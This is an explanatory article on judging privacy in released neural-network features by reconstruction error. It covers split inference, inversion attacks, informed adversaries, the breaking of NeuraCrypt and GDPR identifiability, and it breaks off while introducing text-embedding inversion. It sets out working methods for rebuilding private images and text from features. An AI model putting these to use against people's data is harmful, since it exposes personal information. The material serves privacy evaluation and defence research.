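# Reconstruction error as a measure of privacy in learned representations

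## Released features and the practice of testing them by inversion

Reconstruction error measures how closely someone can rebuild a private input, such as a photograph or a medical record, from the numbers a neural network computes from it. Researchers use it to judge privacy in systems that store or transmit those numbers instead of the original data. They train an attacker to rebuild the inputs, compare its output with the originals, and take a large average difference as a sign that the data are safe. The test is probably popular largely because it is simple and yields a single figure. But that figure depends on the attacker, the data the attacker had, and how the evaluator scores the result, and researchers have not agreed on a standard for any of these.

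### A camera that sends features

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. A network that detects people and vehicles well may need more layers than a camera's processor and battery can handle. In split inference, the camera runs the first few layers and sends their output to a server, which runs the rest. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) lists the benefits as lower latency, lower power consumption and, when the intermediate output is smaller than the image, less data to send. Because the server never receives the image itself, people often assume the image is protected, as *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) notes.

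MPEG, the group behind the common video compression formats, is standardizing this arrangement as Feature Coding for Machines, a format for compressing the features that one part of a network sends to another. The format reached the Draft International Standard stage at the group's 156th meeting, according to Multimedia Communication's *MPEG news* (2026). MPEG's project description, *Feature coding for machines*, gives two motives: distributing the computation and coding more efficiently than compressed video allows. Privacy is not among them, and He and colleagues note that engineers usually don't consider it when choosing where to split a network.

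The *encoder* is the part of the network that turns the private input $x$ into the *released features* $z = f(x)$. In the running case, it is the set of layers on the camera. An *attacker* is any person or procedure that tries to learn about $x$ from $z$, such as the company running the server or an intruder who has broken into it. Ordinary encryption of the link stops neither, because the server has to decrypt the features before it can compute with them, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*. A *decoder* is a network that the attacker trains on pairs of inputs and features to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from $z$. The attacker's *auxiliary data* are the inputs, or pairs of inputs and features, available for that training. Someone who buys a camera of the same model can collect as many pairs as they want by pointing it at different scenes and recording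 the features it sends.

The same problem arises beyond cameras. In split learning, two parties train a network in this divided form, so features leave the device during training too. Other systems store features, usually called embeddings, for long periods. A face-recognition system keeps a vector for each enrolled face and compares new faces against it, and a company may give vectors computed from its documents to an outside database service for searching. Zhang, Li and colleagues discuss both cases. The most general name for these schemes is instance encoding. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, use it for any scheme that encodes raw data so that machine learning can run on the encodings while the data stay private. They include split inference, split learning and vertical federated learning,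 in which organisations holding different information about the same people train a model jointly.

### Mean squared error and PSNR

An evaluator who has a reconstruction in hand needs a number for how far it lies from the original. The usual choice is the mean squared error. For an image of $n$ pixel values,

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 .$$

Many papers give the peak signal-to-noise ratio instead, which expresses the same quantity in decibels relative to the largest possible pixel value $M$ (255 for ordinary images):

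$$\mathrm{PSNR}(x,\hat{x}) = 10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x})} .$$

A close reconstruction has a low MSE and a high PSNR, so a defender wants a high MSE and a low PSNR.

If a patch of four grey pixels has values 100, 120, 200 and 50, and the attacker returns 110, 110, 180 and 50, the squared differences are 100, 100, 400 and 0. The MSE is then 150 and the PSNR is $10\log_{10}(65{,}025/150)$, or about 26.4 dB. Each tenfold increase in MSE lowers the PSNR by 10 dB.

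Li (2022) uses the measure in a typical way to evaluate *ResSFL*, a defence for split learning. On a standard set of small photographs, the defence raised the attack's MSE from 0.005 to 0.050 and lowered classification accuracy by about one percentage point, which Li reported as successful mitigation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the peak signal-to-noise ratio fell from 23 dB to 13 dB, and the typical error per pixel grew from about 18 to about 57 grey levels on a 255-level scale.

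### From interpretability to attack

Reconstruction of images from features predates both split inference and the current generation of neural networks. In *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors*, Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez (2011) worked with SIFT, a hand-designed numerical summary of small image regions that search engines used for indexing. For each region of an unknown picture, they looked up visually similar patches in an ordinary image database, warped them into position, stitched them together and filled the gaps by smooth interpolation. A viewer could usually tell what the scene showed. The attack needed the position and shape of each region, but the researchers already warned of a privacy problem for anyone who gives such descriptors away.

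Inversion of deep networks began with a different purpose. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to see what a network retains of an image at each layer. They started from random noise, computed its features, and adjusted the pixels step by step until the features came close to the target $z$:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \; \lVert f(x') - z\rVert^2 + \lambda R(x') .$$

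The second term penalizes images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Several layers retained photographically accurate information. Deeper in the network, many different pictures fit the same features, and the two researchers showed five visibly distinct reconstructions from one code of 1,000 numbers.

A year later Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a trained decoder. They ran images from a large public collection through the encoder, then trained the decoder to predict each image from its features, minimising squared error. Once trained, it took about 5 milliseconds per image, against the 6 seconds reported for the search. Applied to the image classifier AlexNet, the decoder recovered colours and rough contours even from the final class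 probabilities, which give only how likely the image is to show a dog, a teapot and so on.

Security researchers then adopted both techniques. He and colleagues described their work as the first systematic study of input privacy in split inference, with the server as the untrusted party. Using a search much like that of Mahendran and Vedaldi on a small image classifier, they reconstructed inputs with a PSNR of 37.6 dB when the network was split after the first convolutional layer, 19.5 dB after the fourth and 13.4 dB after the sixth. The first figure corresponds to a typical error of three or four grey levels out of 255, which most viewers cannot see. The last corresponds to an error of about 55 levels, and the pictures were hardly recognisable.

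So by 2019 there was a working attack and a number to go with it, but no standard for interpreting the number. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Information Leakage with Neural Architecture Search*, a paper first posted in 2019, wrote that there was "no consensus" on how to measure the privacy loss of features. They wanted an automatic search for a good split point and a good compressed encoder, and such a search needs a privacy score to optimise. They settled on three, each with its own decoder:

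- the inverse of the decoder's MSE, $1/\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x})]$, so that a better reconstruction counts as a larger loss;
- the decoder's average SSIM, an index of structural similarity between two images;
- the accuracy with which a classifier infers from the features a sensitive attribute unrelated to the task, such as whether a person wears glasses when the task is to estimate age.

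They also assumed what they called a worst-case adversary, who trains the decoder on the same data as the system's owner. This gives the attacker generous access to data, but the method is ordinary. The attacker uses one decoder design, modelled on that of Dosovitskiy and Brox, and by default trains it for ten passes over the data. A search that rewards encoders on which this decoder does badly may find encoders that hide the image, but it may equally find encoders that this decoder is slow to learn to invert.

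### What a failed attack leaves open

That ambiguity is present in every test of this kind. Write $D$ for the chosen distance between input and reconstruction, and $\mathrm{err}_D(A)$ for the average error of attack $A$ over the distribution of inputs. The *best-attack error* is the lowest value that any attack on the released features could reach:

$$\mathrm{err}_D^* = \inf_{A'} \; \mathbb{E}\big[D(x, A'(z))\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(x, A(z))\big] = \mathrm{err}_D(A) \quad\text{for every attack } A .$$

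A privacy claim is about the left-hand side, which is a property of the encoder and the data, but an experiment measures the right-hand side. Apart from sampling error, an experiment can therefore establish only an upper bound on the best-attack error. A defender needs a lower bound, which no number of failed attacks will establish.

With squared error the gap between the two sides has an exact form. Dosovitskiy and Brox use the standard result that the best possible reconstruction is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$, the average of all images that could have produced the features, each weighted by its probability. From this it follows that

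$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{MSE}}(A) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]\rVert^2}_{\text{best-attack error}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbb{E}\lVert A(z)-\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]\rVert^2}_{\text{shortfall of the attack}} .$$

A reported MSE is the sum of two errors. One comes from detail that the features do not determine, and the other from a decoder that is too small, trained too briefly or trained on the wrong images. The share due to each cannot be determined from the MSE alone.

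In an extreme case, the attack's shortfall accounts for all of the measured error. Suppose an encoder only reverses the order of the four pixels in the earlier patch and releases 50, 200, 120, 100. An attacker who reads these values as the picture gets an MSE of 4,450 and a PSNR of 11.6 dB, a worse reconstruction than any He and colleagues obtained with their search. An attacker who tries reversing them recovers the patch exactly. The encoder's best-attack error is zero in both cases.

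Real comparisons show the same effect in milder form. On HOG, another hand-designed descriptor, Dosovitskiy and Brox measured an error of 0.63 for the search of Mahendran and Vedaldi and 0.24 for their own decoder, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between two test images. The decoder's error is lower partly because it is trained to reduce image error, while the search only matches features. On the upper layers of AlexNet, the search had produced fairly sharp pictures in which colour and position were entirely wrong. The decoder later recovered colour from the same layers, although anyone judging by the search's pictures would have concluded that those layers discard it.

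Engineers might still follow the advice of He and colleagues, who recommended keeping at least one fully connected layer, which mixes information from the whole image, on the trusted device because their reconstructions became much worse at that point. Their experiment used handwritten digits and their most restricted attacker, who could neither inspect the encoder nor query it. Four years earlier, Dosovitskiy and Brox had recovered colours and approximate object positions from AlexNet's fully connected layers. The failed attack is therefore weak support for the advice, though the advice may still be sensible because deeper features are harder to invert in nearly every study.

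For this reason, Maeng and colleagues call testing with a limited set of attacks "unreliable", and point to encoding schemes that looked private until someone designed a better attack. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, go further and call reliance on empirical evaluation alone "unsound". Both papers instead propose lower bounds on the reconstruction error.

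A successful attack is much firmer evidence, but some reconstructions look good because the attacker knows what pictures are generally like. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG and SIFT features from greyscale images, and their decoder still coloured grass, sky and trees correctly most of the time. Since the features held no colour measurements, the decoder must have identified the grass from the features and coloured it green based on its training. An attack should therefore count as successful only if its error is lower than that of the *prior-only guess*, the best reconstruction available to someone who knows the distribution of images but has not seen the features. Such an attack proves that the features leak information about the input, and later experiments cannot overturn that result.

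### The attacker and the distance

An evaluator must choose the attack $A$ and the distance $D$ in the formula for best-attack error. Papers often report one number that reflects both choices, although mistakes in the two choices have different consequences.

Recent results from Perera and colleagues show how much measured leakage depends on the attack. They tested several inversion methods on features from ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, with and without a published defence called DISCO, and retrained every method on the defended features. One of their scores measures how well a segmentation model finds objects in the recovered images. With an older inversion method, the defence more than halves this score, from 11.7% to 4.8%. With their own method, which uses a generative image model to fill in details the features don't determine, the score falls only from 65.9% to 60.2%. Only the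 inversion method differs between the two comparisons. For any fixed score, the stronger attack gives the better estimate of what leaks, so an evaluator who finds a still stronger one should replace the old figure.

Reconstructions with similar pixel error can differ widely in how recognizable their content is. On the undefended features, the older method had a slightly better PSNR than the newer one (20.85 dB against 20.78 dB). But CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, gave the recovered image the same class as the original in 24.1% of cases for the older method and 80.6% for the newer. Which figure matters depends on what the owner of the camera wants to hide. Pixel error may be a fair measure if the secret is the exact texture of a wall, but a PSNR of 21 dB gives little assurance that the features hide whether a child was in the room. Hwang and colleagues note that a reconstruction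 can reveal sensitive content despite a high MSE, or reveal nothing that matters despite a low one.

Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, separate the two choices mathematically. They study a slightly different problem, what someone can recover about a training record by watching a model train, but the separation also applies here. One part of their result limits the information available to any attacker, whatever the method. The analyst then chooses the representation in which to measure error, such as raw pixels, one region of the image or the features of a perceptual model. Changing the representation doesn't change the limit on information and only requires recalculating the properties of the data in that representation.

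The choices interact at one point, because the best attack under one distance may not be the best under another. The conditional mean is optimal for MSE but blurry wherever the candidate images differ, so it can do poorly on a score that rewards recognisable detail. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues therefore trained a separate decoder for each of their three measures. An evaluator who trains one decoder on squared error and then scores its output for recognisable content has tested an attacker who was minimising squared error rather than trying to recover recognisable content.

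## Deciding what must stay secret and what the attacker knows

Before choosing a distance, an evaluator has to decide which disclosure would do harm. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, give the example of a photograph of a car. If an attack reveals the licence plate, the owner may have lost their privacy even though the reconstructed background is wrong. The researchers therefore call the choice of error function, and of the threshold for a successful attack, a "policy question". The function and threshold together should capture the smallest leak that would significantly harm the person involved.

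Suppose the plate covers 2,000 pixels of a one-megapixel grey image. An attacker who recovers the plate perfectly but is off by 50 grey levels on all the remaining pixels gets a PSNR of about 14 dB. An attacker who recovers everything except the plate, and is off by 100 levels on each plate pixel, gets about 35 dB. PSNR therefore ranks the attack that missed the plate as far more damaging.

An evaluator who cares about plates could count wrongly read characters instead, but would still need a threshold. If a plate has seven characters, five correct ones plus the car's model and colour may be enough to find the owner. The right threshold depends on who might look for the owner and what would happen if they succeeded, which can't be determined from the features.

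### The informed adversary

Balle and colleagues study a neighbouring problem, in which the attacker sees a finished model and tries to rebuild one of the examples used to train it. Their *informed adversary* has:

- every training example except the target;
- the model's parameters;
- the training algorithm, including settings such as the learning rate;
- optionally, side knowledge about the target, such as a collection of similar images.

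They admit that this attacker is unrealistic but defend each assumption. Differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how much one person's record can affect what an organisation releases, also implicitly assumes an attacker who knows all the other examples. Attackers can get the parameters because developers publish models or ship them in products that others can reverse-engineer. Keeping the training algorithm secret would be privacy through obscurity, which protects data only until someone finds out how the system works.

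The general argument for a well-informed attacker is short. Write $\mathrm{err}_D^*(K)$ for the best-attack error when the attacker has knowledge $K$ as well as the features. An attacker can always ignore part of what they know, so

$$K \subseteq K' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{err}_D^*(K') \le \mathrm{err}_D^*(K).$$

A proven lower bound on reconstruction error for a well-informed attacker also holds for any attacker who knows less. A failed experiment with a well-informed attacker doesn't guarantee that less-informed attackers will fail, because the decoder may have made poor use of the information it had. If an attacker with little knowledge can reconstruct the input, so can any attacker who knows more.

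Balle and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker's knowledge to see which mattered. They counted an attack as successful if its average MSE was lower than the average distance from a target to the most similar image the attacker already had. An attack that meets this threshold has extracted something specific to the target, but the leak is not necessarily harmful.

| What the attacker has | MSE, handwritten digits | MSE, small photographs |
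|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| The model's outputs but not its parameters | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Everything except the parameters' random starting values | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |
| *Threshold for success* | *0.0232* | *0.0291* |

Hiding the parameters quadrupled the attack's error on photographs but didn't stop it. The attack failed when the researchers hid the random values that training started from, even when they gave the attacker 500 differently initialised models for each of 10,000 images. A developer relying on intuition would probably have hidden the parameters first. Developers can't always hide the starting values, however, because many models start from a public one.

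### What someone attacking features may have

For released features, access to the encoder matters most. An attacker with its weights can search for an image whose features match, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did. One who can only query the encoder can still collect pairs of images and features to train a decoder. An attacker with neither kind of access may have obtained pairs elsewhere. *Reconstruction of Privacy-Sensitive Data from Protected Templates* (2019) treats an encoder with unknown parameters as the more practical case, and trains its decoder using either existing pairs or queries to the encoder. If an attack without the weights fails, the result supports a privacy claim only while the weights stay secret, which may not be long if the encoder is in a camera sold in shops.

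Pairs of images and features help an attacker most when the features come from the encoder under attack. *TrustCLIP* (2026), a defence for the image features of CLIP, distinguishes an attacker trained on ordinary CLIP features from one trained on the defended features. If the first attacker fails, the defence may only have changed how the features encode the image, as an encoder that reversed the order of the pixels would. An attacker with *unpaired* data has images and features but doesn't know which belong together, and has to match them before training an ordinary decoder. A failed attack on unpaired data therefore doesn't show that an attacker with pairs would fail.

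The attacker's auxiliary images may also differ in kind from the private ones. When Balle and colleagues drew the auxiliary images from CIFAR-100 rather than CIFAR-10, the results barely changed. This was a mild test, because the two collections show different objects but both contain tiny photographs from the same original source. A decoder trained on holiday pictures might reconstruct chest X-rays badly. That would be little evidence that a hospital's images are safe, because an attacker could train on large public collections of chest X-rays instead.

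Most tests reconstruct one input from one set of features, but a real attacker may see much more. A camera sends features for every frame, and several frames of the same face can reveal details that a single frame lacks. In split learning, the parties also exchange gradients, which are used to update the network's weights. *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning* (2023) found that these gradients reveal private attributes and labels. On a dataset about people's incomes, the attack tested 840 possibilities per record in about 17 seconds.

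The encoder keeps changing during training, which also complicates the attack. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Partitioned Attributes* (2021) considers one attacker who collects all the pairs in a single training round and another who gathers them over many rounds. The second attacker gets more pairs, but they come from different versions of the encoder, so the decoder has to work across versions. Testing a single message gives evidence only about that message, so a claim about a whole training run needs to be tested against an attacker who has recorded the run.

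### Hiding the encoder or giving it away

Designers usually don't know which of these attackers they will face. Li, Lai and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *PrivyNet* by assuming that the attacker has the original images and their features but doesn't know the encoder. PrivyNet takes the first layers of a publicly available image network, keeps only some of their output channels, and sends the resulting features to a cloud service for training. An attacker might obtain matching images and features by inserting images into a database and observing the features produced, but wouldn't know which network, layers and channels produced them. Li and colleagues considered this secrecy important because knowledge of the encoder would allow more sophisticated attacks, whose damage would be hard to evaluate or limit.

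Li and colleagues proposed protecting the secret by drawing the encoder from a large pool of public networks and by choosing channels at random in the intermediate layers as well as at the output. The second precaution is necessary. In one of their set-ups, the encoder outputs 8 of the 128 channels in a layer, which allows about 1.4 trillion selections. But if the earlier layers were unchanged, an attacker with a single pair could run the public network on the image and compare each released channel with each of the 128 candidates, which takes only 1,024 comparisons. Removing channels from the earlier layers changes the values and blocks this shortcut, but an attacker with many pairs could still try to fit the missing choices. Li and colleagues did not test such an attack. Their reported PSNR comes from a decoder that does not use the public networks, so it gives little evidence about an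 attacker who does.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues give their worst-case adversary the owner's data because a defender cannot control what an attacker obtains. Maeng and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the encoder except the random noise it adds, and who may use any knowledge of the data distribution. Hwang and colleagues make the same assumptions, and point out that much other work assumes an attacker who lacks the encoder, the distribution or both.

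The objection to security by obscurity is easy to overstate, because all encryption relies on a secret. Cryptographers publish the method and keep only a key secret, then ask whether the key survives when an attacker sees many examples of its use. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Complex-Valued Neural Networks for Privacy Protection*, follow that pattern more closely than PrivyNet does. They publish the whole network. For each input, the device mixes the true features $a$ with decoy features $b$ and rotates the result by a fresh random angle $\theta$:

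$$z = e^{i\theta}(a + ib).$$

The server's layers preserve the rotation, so the device can undo it when the answer comes back. Pairs from earlier messages don't reveal the next angle. But an angle is a very short key, so an attacker can try many. The protection therefore depends on wrong angles producing features as plausible as those from the right one, and the researchers trained the encoder to achieve this. On ten versions of a small-image classifier, the reconstruction error of their attacks rose from about 0.1 to at least 0.24, while classification error changed by less than two percentage points. Publishing the network makes the test fairer, but the figures come from particular attacks and don't guarantee protection against others.

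### The breaking of NeuraCrypt

A sharp dispute over realistic assumptions concerns medical images. In *NeuraCrypt* (2021), Adam Yala and colleagues proposed that hospitals publish encoded X-rays for others to train models on. Each hospital encodes all its images with one network, whose random weights it keeps secret. The network cuts each image into patches, transforms each patch, adds a signal that depends on the patch's position, and shuffles the results. Yala's team proved perfect privacy for an idealised family of encoders, but acknowledged that the proof did not cover their actual network and set public challenges to test the network.

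In one challenge, the attacker receives a set of images and their encodings in scrambled order, and must match each image to its encoding. Random guessing gets one match right on average. Carlini, Garg and colleagues matched all 14,643 chest X-rays in under six hours on one machine (*NeuraCrypt is not private*, 2021).

The researchers first generated random encoders of the same design and trained a model to judge whether a given patch could have produced a given encoded patch. When they extended this to whole images, they matched about 2% of them correctly to their encoded versions. The position signals made encoded patches from the same place resemble one another, so the researchers could undo the shuffling, which raised the accuracy to about 50%. They then improved the matching until it was perfect and recovered the secret encoder by fitting a copy to the matched images. Each encoded image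 contains about half a million numbers and the encoder has about 30 million parameters, so by their count 60 correctly matched pairs are enough to determine it.

NeuraCrypt's designers replied that the attack "does not reflect a real-world scenario", because someone who already has every X-ray has no reason to attack the encodings. Their main challenge, which remained unsolved, gives the attacker the encodings and other X-rays from the same distribution. They agreed that an attacker might obtain a few of the original images, but considered that case closer to the unsolved challenge.

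Carlini and colleagues answered that cryptographers have long considered an attacker who sees only encoded messages too weak a test. A patient can obtain a known image by asking the hospital for a copy of their scan. Attacks also tend to improve, and a hospital cannot recall a published dataset, so a method discovered ten years later would expose the same patients.

The designers' criticism of the experiment is fair, because the attacker had all the originals and the figure of 60 pairs comes from counting unknowns, not from an attack that started with 60 images. Carlini and colleagues concede that they had no attack on encodings alone, and that NeuraCrypt was safe for the time being where only encodings were available. But Carlini and colleagues' argument is stronger for a permanent public release, because the privacy claim has to hold for as long as the scans are sensitive. It fails if enough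 patients' images become known and someone can link them to their encodings. Assuming that the attacker knows less might be reasonable for features that a server deletes within seconds, provided the evaluator states the assumption as part of the result.

A defence built for an attacker who knows almost everything may discard detail that the server needs. A sensible compromise is to assume that the attacker knows the encoder and has plenty of similar data, because a single leak or purchase can supply both permanently. Knowledge about a particular target, such as other photographs of the same person, varies more from case to case, so an evaluator can reasonably consider who is likely to have it.

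### Means reasonably likely to be used

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person. According to a summary by the law firm Keller and Heckman (2025), Recital 26 requires considering every means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify someone. The recital mentions cost, time and available technology. An evaluator therefore need not consider an attacker with unlimited computing power, but testing one convenient decoder is not enough when better ones are readily available.

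*EDPS v SRB* raised the question of whose means of identifying people count. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a code in place of each commenter's name. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the board should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data.

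In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that such coded data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". The coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, even though the sender still can. But the court judged the duty to inform people from the sender's position at the time of collection, so the board owed the authors that information whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case arose under the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data exactly as the GDPR does (Baker Botts, *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*).

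If courts reason the same way about released features, the camera's operator, who can see the images, would have to tell people that their data go to a server. Whether the features are personal data for the company running the server would depend on what that company could realistically do. Buying a camera of the same model and training a decoder would cost little, as Li and colleagues needed fewer than 1,000 images to assess PrivyNet's encoders. The company might not even need a decoder, because if it can compare a face's features with those of named photographs, it can identify the person directly, even when the reconstruction error is large.

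The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would make the definition of personal data depend on a controller's own technical ability to identify people, according to *When data relate to us*, by the digital-rights group EDRi. EDRi warns that companies could then escape the rules simply by claiming they cannot identify anyone. A company could cite its own failed reconstruction attack as evidence for this claim, which would give it a reason to test with a weak attacker.

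On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names by codes (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). This was their position for negotiations with the European Parliament, and on 17 November the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. The existing definition and the court's reading of it therefore still applied in early December 2026.

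## Building an attacker whose failure means something

After deciding what the attacker knows, an evaluator has to build an attacker strong enough for its failure to count as evidence. Most attacks on released features search for an input that reproduces the features, train a decoder on examples, or use the features to steer a generative model. Features that one method fails to invert may be easy to invert with another.

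### Search, decoders and generative models

A search attack, such as Mahendran and Vedaldi's, adjusts one guessed input until its features match $z$. It normally needs the encoder's weights but no training pairs, so it suits someone who has the encoder but little similar data. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, often thousands of steps per image.

A search can get stuck at a guess that no small change improves. It can also match the features closely and still return the wrong picture, because many pictures have nearly the same features. If the encoder adds no noise, an evaluator can tell these cases apart, since the true input has a feature distance of exactly zero. A search that ends far from zero has missed a better match, so its large reconstruction error is not evidence that the features are private.

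A trained decoder doesn't need the weights, but it tends to fail when the attacker has few pairs of inputs and features, or pairs from the wrong kind of data. It can also fail because of its design. Most image decoders are convolutional, so they assume that neighbouring features describe neighbouring parts of the picture. If a defence breaks that arrangement, the decoder may return a grey blur even though the features still contain the picture.

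The third method starts from a generative model that already knows what ordinary images or sentences look like, so the attacker only has to train the part that connects the features to it. In FIA-Flow, an attack by Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, the generative model is Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator that works on compressed codes instead of pixels. One network turns the features into a rough code $c_0$. A second network, adapted from the generator, learns the difference between rough codes and the codes of the true images. The attack adds the predicted difference $v$ in a single step,

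$$\hat{c} = c_0 + v(c_0),$$

and the generator's own decoder turns $\hat{c}$ into a picture. Ren and colleagues trained both networks with 4,096 pairs and no access to the encoder's weights. An earlier decoder in their comparison used 1.28 million images. FIA-Flow gets by with so few pairs because Stable Diffusion has already learned from an enormous number of other pictures.

A generative attack returns a convincing result whether or not the features support its details. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) tests for this in text by masking words in a sentence and comparing the probabilities the attacker's model gives the original words and similar substitutes, with and without the sentence's embedding. If the embedding doesn't make the original words more likely relative to the substitutes, the model is relying on its general knowledge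 of language. A generator may instead understate what the features contain, by pulling an unfamiliar kind of image towards something it can already generate.

### Why a measured error can be too high

The first formula for a reported MSE separated the best-attack error from the attack's shortfall. Learning theory splits the shortfall further. Take a decoder of fixed design, and let $H$ be the set of all functions it can compute with some choice of weights. Let $A_H$ be the function in $H$ with the lowest average error over all inputs, $A_m$ the one with the lowest error on the attacker's $m$ training pairs, and $\hat{A}$ the one that training actually found. Then

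$$\mathrm{err}(\hat{A}) - \mathrm{err}^* = \underbrace{\mathrm{err}(A_H)-\mathrm{err}^*}_{\text{model too small}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{err}(A_m)-\mathrm{err}(A_H)}_{\text{too little data}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{err}(\hat{A})-\mathrm{err}(A_m)}_{\text{poor optimisation}} .$$

"Too small" includes having the wrong structure, as when a convolutional decoder is used on scrambled features. The optimisation term can be negative, unlike the model and data terms, because stopping training early sometimes gives lower error on new inputs than fitting the training pairs perfectly.

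Nobody can measure the terms exactly, since $A_H$ and the best-attack error are unknown, but comparing the decoder's errors on training images and new images gives a good hint of their sizes. A decoder that reproduces its training images well and new images badly needs more training pairs. If it does badly even on its training images, more pairs are unlikely to help, because the decoder is too small, the training run went poorly, or the features lack the information. The evaluator should try a larger decoder and a longer or better-tuned run before concluding that the encoder removed the information.

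*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) isolated the optimisation term unusually cleanly. Elazar and Goldberg studied adversarial training, a common defence in which the encoder learns its task while learning to defeat an attacker, the adversary, that trains alongside it. Their encoder read tweets and predicted whether the emojis removed from them were positive or negative. The sensitive attribute was the race of each tweet's author, which they approximated from dialect labels. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

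Elazar and Goldberg's encoder still leaked information after 50 passes over the data, although the adversary's accuracy of 49.0% suggested complete protection. When they froze the encoder and trained a fresh attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, its accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. Size and data can't explain the difference. The adversary probably did worse because the encoder's weights kept changing to reduce its accuracy, while the fresh attacker trained against a fixed encoder.

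The defence did remove some information, since an attacker reached 64.5% on an encoder trained without it. It removed much less information about gender. The adversary was again close to chance, but a fresh attacker reached 58.5%, compared with 60.1% without the defence. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. These helped somewhat, but none removed all the demographic information. A defender should therefore never report the training adversary's accuracy as the result of a privacy test.

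### Defended images and deep layers

Fresh training is not always enough. Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, a paper from 2022, tested three defences for split inference: adversarial training, random noise, and setting most of the features to zero at random. The usual attack trains a decoder directly on pairs of images and defended features. Yang and colleagues added an intermediate step:

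1. Train a stand-in for the undefended model on similar images.
2. Run the same images through the stand-in and the defended encoder.
3. Train a network to turn the defended features into the stand-in's clean ones.
4. Train a decoder, jointly with that network, to turn the cleaned features into images.

The ordinary decoder had an MSE of 0.124 on celebrity photographs when the network was split early and defended by adversarial training, while the new attack had an MSE of 0.032. The new attack also raised SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, from 0.370 to 0.618. An attack on undefended features reached 0.785. The new attack cut the error by 48% under the noise defence and 41% under the zeroing defence. Both attackers could query the defended encoder and train on its output, so the ordinary decoder's extra error came from how it learned.

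The advantage almost vanished at the deepest split points. After the pooling layer near the end of the network, the new attack lowered the MSE only from 0.187 to 0.184, and one layer later it did slightly worse than the old one. Yang and colleagues concluded that engineers should keep at least one fully connected layer on the device, as He and colleagues had concluded from a weaker attack. The new evidence is better, but both attacks in the comparison ended in the same kind of decoder and minimised squared error, so they may well share a weakness on deep features.

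FIA-Flow is a useful check because it belongs to a different family. Ren and colleagues attacked undefended features from ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, taken just before its pooling layer. They then used a classifier to label 1,000 reconstructions. It labelled none correctly for the search of Mahendran and Vedaldi and 36.8% correctly for FIA-Flow. When Ren and colleagues removed the generative refinement and kept only the network that produces the rough code, the figure fell to 4.4%, with almost the same PSNR. Guessing among the 1,000 image classes would be right about 0.1% of the time, so most of the correct labels must reflect information in the features. The classifier was also a ResNet-50, which may favour reconstructions of ResNet-50 features, but FIA-Flow was also well ahead when a vision-language model compared descriptions of the images.

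The choice of attacker mattered as much for judging defences. On early ResNet-50 features protected by DISCO, the defence that Perera and colleagues later tested, the classifier recognised 0.1% of the search's reconstructions and 59.0% of FIA-Flow's. Without DISCO, the figures were 13.4% and 71.3%. An evaluator who used only the search would have concluded that DISCO stops nearly all reconstruction attacks, when it had mainly stopped one that performed poorly even without the defence.

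### Text embeddings

The best-documented reversal concerns text embeddings, lists of numbers that companies often store on the assumption that they preserve a passage's topic but not its words. Song and Raghunathan (2020) tested this assumption in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* by trying to recover the words in sentences from books, ignoring word order. They scored attacks by F1, which combines the share of guessed words that are correct with the share of the sentence's words that are found.

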